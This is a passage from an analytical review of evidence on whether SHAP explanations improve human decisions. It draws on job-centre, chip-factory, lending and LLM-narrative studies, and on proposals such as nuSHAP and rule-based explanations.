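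Changes to the model's rating are better evidence of disagreement, but they show only whether a counsellor found the rating too high or too low. In the 2022 paper, recipients of the social integration subsidy tend to have high final ratings, but counsellors also tend to lower the model's ratings for them. This is possible if counsellors agree that recipients are at risk but think the model overestimates the risk. Counsellors who lowered graduates' ratings may have thought the same, without believing that a degree protects against unemployment. The scale also contributes to the pattern, because counsellors cannot raise a rating that is already high.

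The older model may also have influenced the counsellors. If it rated graduates as lower risk than the new model did, counsellors who lowered the new model's rating may have been following the older one. Both groups saw the older model, so it does not by itself bias the comparison between them, but it makes it less certain that the counsellors' changes reflect "prior belief". Neither paper reports how often the two models disagreed.

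A belief that conflicts with the model may also be correct. Ernst, Spinnewijn and Mueller (2024) found in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* that counsellors appear to have valuable information about jobseekers' prospects that the risk score doesn't capture. Wan and colleagues accept that conflict could improve decisions in such cases, and that an organisation can't know in advance whether it will.

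### How much six centres can establish

The trial's biggest weakness is that the researchers randomised whole centres, because technical limitations prevented them from assigning SHAP to individual counsellors. Counsellors in one centre share managers, habits and a local job market, so their decisions may resemble one another for reasons unrelated to SHAP. One centre handled 62% of all registrations in the group without SHAP during the trial, so its peculiarities have a lot of influence on that group's results.

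To test the 2022 result, Wan and colleagues repeatedly drew cases at random and recalculated the difference. Only 5% of these random differences exceeded 0.066, so the observed difference of 0.284 looked extremely unlikely to be due to chance. But this procedure treats the cases as if each one had been randomly assigned separately.

A test that matched the design would reshuffle the centres. The number of ways to choose three of six centres to receive SHAP is

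$$\binom{6}{3}=\frac{6\times5\times4}{3\times2\times1}=20$$

The smallest one-sided p-value this trial could produce is 1/20, or 0.05, which would occur if the real assignment produced the largest effect of all 20 assignments.

The 2024 paper has a similar problem, since it reports no adjustment for the grouping of cases into centres. If, even without SHAP, the accuracy gap between cases with and without college education on the list had a standard deviation of five points across centres, the standard error of the 10.4-point effect would rise from 3.0 points to about 5.1. With only six centres, an effect would then have to be about 14 points to reach statistical significance. The five-point figure is invented, but such variation would not be surprising, especially as the pandemic began during the trial and may have affected graduates' jobs differently in different towns.

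Wan and colleagues offer two arguments in the 2022 paper against the possibility that differences between centres explain the results. First, counsellors in the two groups did not differ significantly in age, education, gender or length of service, although they did differ in the number of jobseekers they saw each month (p = 0.04). This suggests that the staff were similar, but it doesn't rule out differences in the local job market. Second, the effect on confidence grew as the contrast in matches grew, a pattern that differences between centres would have to reproduce. But the three comparisons use the same cases with four or more matches, and each wider comparison group contains the narrower ones. If only the cases with no matches were unusual, the same pattern would appear, because adding more ordinary cases would dilute the effect.

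A difference in graduates' job prospects can't easily explain the whole 2024 result. If graduates near the SHAP centres had found work more easily, high ratings that counsellors kept would have been wrong more often, but those they lowered would have been right more often. If graduates there had found work less easily, the reverse would be true. Both kinds of rating were less accurate, though the loss for kept ratings was small enough to be chance. Centres might still differ in how well their counsellors judge graduates. The researchers could check this by comparing the centres' ratings from before the trial, or by publishing the 2024 estimate for each centre.

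A separate analysis of the trial, *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), found that explanations slightly increased confidence and had a negligible effect on the quality of decisions. A negligible overall effect is compatible with harm in a small group of cases. The 2021 analysis probably predates the collection of final outcomes in December of that year, so the two papers may measure quality differently. Still, someone deciding whether to give SHAP to every counsellor should consider the overall effect as well as the effect for graduates.

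*Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers* reports a trial with a stronger design, which randomised individual cases at the employment service of the Swiss canton of Fribourg. Caseworkers saw predictions of how long some of their clients would stay unemployed. The trial tested predictions, not explanations, but researchers could test SHAP in the same way. The drawback of randomising cases is that a caseworker may apply what she learns from one client's explanation to clients whose explanations she doesn't see.

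### Choosing machines in a chip factory

SHAP has also helped a company find useful changes to its production. For *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (2022), Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel worked with Hitachi ABB, whose factory in Lenzburg, Switzerland, makes transistor chips in 200 steps. The factory scraps chips that fail the final test. The researchers trained a model on 957 past batches to predict yield (the share of chips that pass) from 3,614 production measurements.

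The researchers averaged the size of each measurement's SHAP scores over all the batches and added up the averages for each production step, rather than asking engineers to judge single predictions with a SHAP chart. An implantation step, which introduces impurities into the silicon, had the highest total, and an etching step came second. The engineers could not change the measurements directly, but suspected that the measurements depended on which machine performed the step.

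The researchers therefore calculated the average SHAP score for each machine. In the implantation step, one machine averaged +2.40 and the other two −11.42 and −13.40. In the etching step, the best of four machines averaged +1.57 and the worst −13.48. The researchers proposed using the best machine in each step and moving the others to work where they would do less harm.

Hitachi ABB tested this on a new batch of 24 wafers, the silicon slices it cuts into chips. It divided them into four groups of six and processed them identically except in the two chosen steps. To keep its real yields secret, the company rescaled them so that 0 was the worst past batch and 100 was the best.

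| Machines used | Scaled yield |
|---|---|
| Worst in both steps | 38.2 |
| Best for implantation only | 50.6 |
| Best for etching only | 85.7 |
| Best in both steps | 86.0 |

The 48-point gap is between the worst and best machines, but the factory was already using good machines for many batches. Compared with the average past batch, which had a scaled yield of 82.1, the two changes reduced yield loss by 21.7%.

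The SHAP totals ranked the implantation step first, but almost all of the gain in the test came from changing the etching machine. Senoner and colleagues explain that the totals also reflect how often the factory had used the bad machines. A manager who could fund only one change and followed the ranking would have chosen the less useful one for this batch.

The company then applied the method to a different chip, which it chose for its low yield. After it made two changes to etching steps, yield loss fell by 51.3% between February to June 2020 and July to August 2020. There was no untreated group, so other changes in the factory may have contributed. An unusually low yield also often improves somewhat on its own.

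The experiment is good evidence that the recommended machines were better, although it used only one batch. It is weaker evidence for SHAP itself, because no group of engineers looked for improvements without it. Senoner and colleagues did compare SHAP with other methods. A lasso regression missed the etching step, and a decision tree failed to identify the worst etching machine. In the later rollout, the company's usual tools had not detected the two steps that SHAP identified. The paper does not compare SHAP with ranking the machines in each step by their past yields, which might have identified the same problem machines.

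### Trying an action and checking the result

Unlike the job centres, the factory used SHAP to choose where to look, then ran a controlled test to check whether the suggestion was right. Senoner and colleagues consider such a test necessary because their method relies on correlations and can't guarantee that a change will work. If the scores had pointed to the wrong machine, the company would have lost some wafers and learned of the error.

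A counsellor can't observe how the same jobseeker's following year would have gone under different circumstances. Long-term unemployment takes at least a year to show up, and the counsellors in the trial got no feedback even then. Some might have read "college education" as a cause of unemployment, as people in the interview studies did with other features, and they would have had no way to find out that this was wrong.

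The factory's method also averaged scores over hundreds of batches, which reduces the effect of errors in individual explanations, whereas the counsellors had to judge one person from one list. The factory's engineers could also look for a physical cause once they knew where the problem was. They suggested that two of the implantation machines shed particles and that one type of etching machine scratched wafers while loading them.

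An explanation may also help with individual decisions if people can check it on the spot. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers inspected electronic products for defects and radiologists examined medical images, with help from an AI that either gave no explanation or added heatmaps. Both groups performed better with the heatmaps. A worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether there is a defect. A counsellor who sees a jobseeker's degree in a SHAP list can confirm that the jobseeker has one, but the list offers no similar way to check what the degree means for her prospects.

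### Field evidence from shops and lenders

Seeing more of how a model works can also lead staff to reject good advice. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues compared an interpretable model with an uninterpretable one in a field experiment at a large fashion company, where employees decided how many products to send to each shop. According to Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, people may be more inclined to question recommendations when they can see how the algorithm works. The employees used a transparent model instead of SHAP scores, but the pattern resembles that in the job centres, where most of the estimated harm came from counsellors who overruled the model.

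More recent trials in lending suggest that second-guessing the machine can help under some conditions. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) worked with a large Asian microloan company and varied how much information its evaluators had and whether they saw machine explanations. Evaluators given only the extra information or only the explanations did not improve on the machine's decisions. When evaluators had both, their involvement significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone, and gender gaps shrank.

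Lu and Zhang attribute this to active rethinking. Evaluators connected newly noticed features with others they had overlooked, and so corrected some of the machine's mistakes. Wan and colleagues propose the opposite, that one displayed feature draws attention away from the rest. The difference might be due to the amount of other information on the screen, the task, or the kind of explanation. Because the trial concerns machine explanations in general, it is not direct evidence about SHAP.

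Encouraging people to question the model may also matter. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes another field experiment by Lu, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. In the job-centre trial, counsellors could overrule the model and were given an information session about it, but they received no feedback to help them learn when to overrule it.

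Staff may also have reasons to avoid explanations. *Preference for Explainable AI* reports an experiment with real $10,000 loans in which people acted as loan officers. They overrode the AI's most profitable recommendation more often when an explanation revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This tendency faded when the researchers described the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics.

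## Whether attribution scores should be trusted as explanations

Most experiments with SHAP are too small to be conclusive on their own, so pooling results across studies helps. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that compared the performance of people, an AI, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

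Martech Zone, a marketing website, reports a pooled effect of Hedges' *g* = −0.23, with a 95% interval that excludes zero. Hedges' *g* measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so this is a small loss. The website wrongly describes the human-AI combination as worse than either partner alone. If a person is right 60% of the time, an AI 80%, and the two together 75%, this analysis counts the combination as a loss because it does worse than the AI, even though it does better than the person.

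According to MIT Sloan, combinations of people and AI were most likely to succeed where people alone outperformed the AI, and in tasks that involved creating content. In fraud review and risk prediction, people usually neither outperform the AI nor create content.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman report in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that the same meta-analysis found no significant improvement in decisions from explanations. Only about half of the studies provided an explanation, so the meta-analysis was probably largely comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks, models and participants. It also covered many kinds of explanation, and an average effect near zero could include some that helped and others that harmed.

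Individual studies have had mixed results. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* describes a study by Wang and Yin (2022) in which people judged whether defendants would reoffend. For people with some knowledge of the task, showing each feature's contribution met more of the researchers' goals, such as helping people judge when to trust the model. In a study by Valerie Chen and colleagues (2023), feature-based explanations tended to increase overreliance when the AI was wrong.

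*Beyond AI advice* (2026) covers 16 explanation conditions from earlier experiments, with 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. It compares AI advice with an explanation to a method that collects the person's and the AI's judgements independently and then combines them. Combining independent judgements was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons. For expert dermatologists, it raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, while adding explanations to the AI's advice brought no improvement.

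The independent method did worse than AI advice with explanations only in some of the tests on deceptive hotel reviews, where people alone did barely better than chance and so had little to contribute. When people know something about the task, asking for their view before they see the AI's may help more than adding a chart.

### The most that an explanation could add

A null result is hard to interpret without knowing how much room there was for improvement. Guo and colleagues propose a way to calculate this before anyone runs an experiment. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how the features relate to the truth, and compare her with someone who knows only how common each outcome is. The most that any explanation could add is

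$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid x]\Bigr]-\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

Here *x* stands for the features of a case, *a* for the action, *s* for the truth, and *u* for the payoff. The first term is the average payoff of the ideal decision-maker, who picks the best action for each case. The second is the payoff from taking the single best action every time.

Suppose that 30 of 100 payments are fraudulent and each correct decision earns 1 point. Someone who ignores the features does best by approving every payment, which earns 70 points. Now suppose that 40 of the payments come from new accounts, and that 28 of those are fraudulent, compared with 2 of the other 60. If account age is the only useful feature, the ideal decision-maker blocks all payments from new accounts and approves the rest, which earns 86 points. The difference is 16 points, so no explanation of the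 model can add more than that.

Real analysts already capture some of those points. In the second step, researchers therefore collect people's decisions without the explanation and calculate how well the ideal decision-maker could do with those decisions alone. If the ideal decision-maker would get 80 correct, an explanation can add at most 6 points. The third step is an ordinary experiment that measures how much people improve when they see the explanation.

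The method also implies that the ideal decision-maker gains nothing from SHAP scores, because the software calculates them from the features and the model, and she already knows everything the features reveal about the truth. Explanations can help only because real people use the features imperfectly. If people know things the model doesn't, such as a customer's recent move, the maximum is higher, and Guo and colleagues allow for this by adding people's own decisions to the features.

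With images or text, every case is unique, so a naive calculation would make the ideal decision-maker look perfect. The researchers therefore group similar cases together, and the estimated maximum depends partly on how they do this.

As an illustration, the researchers analysed chest X-rays and the decision whether to perform a biopsy. Using the features could improve a doctor's score by about 0.12, or 25% of the score the doctor would get by ignoring them. SHAP and LIME scores alone were less informative about the disease than examples of similar patients. Neither the scores nor the examples added much to the doctors' decisions, although the researchers simulated those decisions by applying rules to radiology reports.

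### Random highlights that improved decisions

Guo and colleagues then reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive hotel reviews and an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) on judging whether book or beer reviews were positive. The table shows how much adding an explanation changed accuracy when the other information stayed the same.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
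|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | Highlights on the words that mattered to the model | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Deceptive reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Deceptive reviews | Highlights on random words | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Positive or negative, books | Four kinds | 0 to +1 | −1 to 2 across all four |
| Positive or negative, beer | Four kinds | −2 to 0 | −3 to 1 across all four |

Random highlights produced about 7 of the 10 points that real highlights did, so the choice of words accounts for only about 3 points, and even that is uncertain because the intervals overlap. A plausible reason is that any highlighting made people more willing to follow the AI, which was far better at the task than they were, but the reanalysis did not test this.

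The low potential value of the explanations for book and beer reviews fits the results for those reviews, but the calculation doesn't explain why random highlights improved decisions. It gives an upper limit on performance, and people can get closer to that limit for reasons unrelated to what the explanation contains.

The figures for potential value are also less certain because the researchers recreated the explanations that people saw, which were missing from Lai and Tan's data. The main text describes the original highlights as coming from LIME, but the appendix describes them as the ten words with the largest weights in a linear classifier.

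### Replacing the value function

Researchers disagree about what to do with SHAP in light of the evidence. One response is to keep Shapley's formula but change the value function. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that the average output causes the misranking, and propose this instead:

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

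The idea comes from a measure of voting power that Shapley and Shubik published in 1954. A voter has power to the extent that their vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Likewise, a feature gets credit when fixing it completes a guarantee that fixing the earlier features alone could not provide.

In the two-feature model from the proofs, standard SHAP gave the decisive feature *x*₁ a score of 0 and the irrelevant feature *x*₂ a score of 1/4. Fixing *x*₁ = 1 guarantees the prediction, and fixing *x*₂ = 1 does not, so the new value function gives:

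| Order | *x*₁ adds | *x*₂ adds |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ first, then *x*₂ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| *x*₂ first, then *x*₁ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0 |

This ranking is right. The corrected scores are zero for every irrelevant feature and positive for every relevant one, and they don't depend on how anyone numbers the classes.

*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) describes an earlier compromise that also fixes the two-feature example. Its value function measures how often the prediction stays the same, instead of averaging the output. For a yes-or-no classifier, though, this is nearly the same as averaging the output, so the faults found in yes-or-no functions remain.

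The new tool, nuSHAP, estimates the corrected scores by drawing random orders of the features and recording which feature completes the guarantee in each. With the settings in the 2025 experiments, each estimate has a 98.5% chance of being within 0.0015 of the exact score. Checking a guarantee against every possible input would take too long for complex models, so nuSHAP checks it against a sample of inputs, such as the training data.

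This shortcut can bring back the original error. Suppose the sample for the two-feature model contains (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) but not (0, 1). The only case with *x*₂ = 1 is then the one being explained, so fixing *x*₂ appears to guarantee the prediction. Each feature gets a corrected score of 1/2, although *x*₂ is still irrelevant in the model. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that explanations from a sample may not fully reflect the model, but they also call nuSHAP "guaranteed" not to mislead, which is true only for the sample.

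Researchers compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top three features. Two lists with the same top five features in reverse order would score 0.42. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises, 0.37 for a model of income, 0.05 for a boosted-tree model with 85 features, and 0.00 for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. Ties may explain some of the low figures, because nuSHAP gives all irrelevant features a score of zero, which makes their order arbitrary.

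The overlap shows only that SHAP and nuSHAP disagree, although Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that SHAP was misleading in almost all of these tests. SHAP is wrong by the logic-based definition of importance, but the standard definition would make nuSHAP the wrong one, because it doesn't show how a prediction differs from the average.

The corrected scores can also be misread. The earlier model outputs *x*₂ when *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₃ when *x*₁ = 0. When all three features are 1, the corrected scores are 1/6 for *x*₁, 2/3 for *x*₂ and 1/6 for *x*₃. Someone who changed only *x*₁ to get a different result would get the same output, even though *x*₁ has a positive score. The scores are also never negative, so a fraud analyst could not use them to see which facts had lowered a payment's risk.

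None of this work has tested the corrected scores on people. The published experiments compare rankings and running times, and Marques-Silva described nuSHAP as still a prototype in a July 2026 talk. It may well rank relevant features more reliably, but there is no evidence yet that it helps people make better decisions.

### Rules and readable models

Another response is to give the decision-maker a rule instead of feature scores. Marques-Silva gives the example of a decision tree with four yes-or-no features, where the explanation for one case is that the model predicts 1 whenever *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₄ = 1. A fraud analyst might read that the model flags every payment above $5,000 from an account less than a month old. Such a rule is easier to check than a bar chart of scores, because one counterexample would disprove it and the analyst doesn't have to know what an average prediction is.

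The same method can list the smallest changes that would alter the prediction. In the four-feature example, these are changing *x*₄ alone or changing *x*₁ and *x*₃ together. This list shows directly which fields to check for a typing error, whereas SHAP scores can lead people to check the wrong ones.

Computing such rules is fast for decision trees and manageable for random forests and boosted trees, the kind of model the Portuguese job centres used. It is harder for neural networks, and in 2025 Marques-Silva and colleagues still regarded reasoning about highly complex models as a challenge, despite recent progress.

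A single case can also have several correct rules. In the four-feature example, *x*₃ and *x*₄ guarantee the prediction, but so do *x*₁ and *x*₄. An analyst who sees only the rule with *x*₁ and *x*₄ may wrongly conclude that *x*₃ is unimportant. For a model with dozens of features, a rule that holds for every possible input may need so many conditions that nobody would read it.

The simplest way to avoid having to explain a model is to use one that people can read in full, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few separate curves. The model is then its own explanation, so the explanation can't misdescribe the model. This is a strong argument for using a readable model when it predicts about as well as a complex one.

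But an accurate explanation doesn't guarantee good decisions. In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiments, explanations in the form of rules made no reliable difference to the accuracy of people's decisions, although the method that produced the rules doesn't logically guarantee that they are correct. In Kaur and colleagues' study, data scientists missed planted errors even when they used a transparent model.

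### Keeping SHAP for developers

A more cautious position is to limit SHAP to the people who build and maintain models, and to test the scores with users before showing them to anyone else. Developers can treat a score as a lead and check it. If SHAP gives a customer's postcode a surprisingly large score, a developer can look for errors in the data, change the postcode and run the model again, or retrain the model without postcodes. The chip factory used SHAP this way.

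A job-centre counsellor can't run such checks. If SHAP did make some ratings worse in the job-centre trial, testing it beforehand would have been much better than months of worse decisions.

However, developers can make the same mistakes. Much of the evidence that people misread SHAP charts comes from people with machine learning experience. Developers also decide which models other people use, so their mistakes can affect many more people than one analyst's. Létoffé and colleagues reject the suggestion that experts can safeguard SHAP by reviewing its results, because they consider such reviews error-prone for complex models.

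A requirement for user tests would also be hard to meet. If analysts are right 70% of the time without SHAP, a test needs about 1,250 decisions per group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of five percentage points, and about 3,500 for an improvement of three. These figures assume that the decisions are independent, which they aren't when a few analysts make all of them. The larger of the two experiments with professional fraud analysts had 500 decisions per condition. An organisation that ran a test of that size would probably find no significant effect, whether or not SHAP was helping.

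A realistic requirement would therefore aim to rule out serious harm, especially when the model is wrong, rather than prove a benefit. Such errors are rarer than correct predictions, but a large rise in overreliance is easier to detect than a small change in average accuracy.

### Scores rewritten as prose

Some developers have instead tried to improve how the scores are presented, by having a language model turn them into a short narrative. They hope people without statistical training will understand a paragraph better than a bar chart. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such narratives help with actual tasks.

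The researchers trained an XGBoost model to forecast a French household's weekly electricity use and calculated SHAP scores for 60 test weeks. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, then wrote a narrative of up to 200 words for each week. Such narratives had received high ratings for plausibility and clarity in earlier work.

The same two language models were the judges in all five experiments, including the simulation tests, and no people took part. The models stood in for non-expert readers, so the results suggest what might happen with people but are not evidence that it does.

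| Task for the language-model judge | Right without narrative | Right with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in a test with placebo narratives | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how a change in the inputs would move the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a forecast from normal data as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
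| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

In every row, the judges had SHAP scores either with or without the narrative, so the table measures what the narrative adds to the scores. None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit, particularly for the fourth task.

In the placebo test, some judges saw a narrative that described a different week. They were right 45.8% of the time, about as often as the other judges. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence regardless of its content. The evidence that the wrong narrative raised confidence is borderline (p = 0.051), and in the first experiment the narrative did not significantly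 raise confidence beyond the effect of the SHAP scores and performance figures.

The last two rows are more worrying. The researchers corrupted the past consumption figures, lowering winter weeks and raising summer weeks, and ran the forecasting model and SHAP again. The narratives accurately described the new scores and made the forecasts sound sensible. Judges who read them caught half as many of the bad forecasts. They also called slightly more of the good forecasts reliable, so the narratives seem to have made judges more willing to approve any forecast.

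This risk applies to SHAP charts as well as prose, because a chart can accurately describe a model that is using bad data. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning when the inputs look unusual, ideally before the narrative. They also recommend testing explanations on tasks before deployment, with both unusual and typical cases. It is unknown whether their results carry over to people, and newer language models might detect the corrupted data.

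### Judging an explanation by the decisions it improves

Guo and colleagues go further and argue that an explanation is valuable only to the extent that it improves performance on a specific task. By this standard, it doesn't matter in itself whether the scores satisfy Shapley's conditions or match a logical definition of relevance. A bank would calculate how much better its analysts could do, check how much of that improvement they already achieve without the explanation, and then measure how much the explanation adds.

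Measuring decisions has a clear advantage over computed measures of quality, which did not predict what reviewers found clear in the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues. It also avoids the argument about which value function is correct. If the marginal and conditional versions lead to equally good decisions, the bank can use whichever takes less computation.

It also allows for explanations that help without revealing the answer. Guo and colleagues argue that even a plain statement that the model is often unreliable may help by leading people to use their own knowledge. A doctor who reads this statement may examine the patient more carefully, even though it contains nothing about that patient. Some researchers instead argue that an explanation must let people verify the AI's recommendation.

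The random highlights are the hardest case for this view because they count as a good explanation by its standard, although they explained nothing. If they worked by making people follow the AI, they would do harm wherever the AI performs worse than its users. A bank could reduce this risk by including a placebo and many cases where the model is wrong in its tests.

The standard also requires someone to decide what counts as a good outcome. A bank, its analysts and its customers may weigh the costs of missed frauds and blocked payments differently. When the costs are uncertain, Guo and colleagues recommend checking whether an explanation has value across a range of them. This helps with the calculation, but it doesn't help when outcomes take a long time to appear, as in the job centres.

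Some people also need explanations for purposes other than prediction. Scores altered to help decision-makers, as Li and Yin's were, might help a lender approve better loans even if they don't describe the model. But if a loan officer told a rejected applicant that the top-scoring feature was the reason for the decision, the applicant might spend months correcting something that played no part in it.
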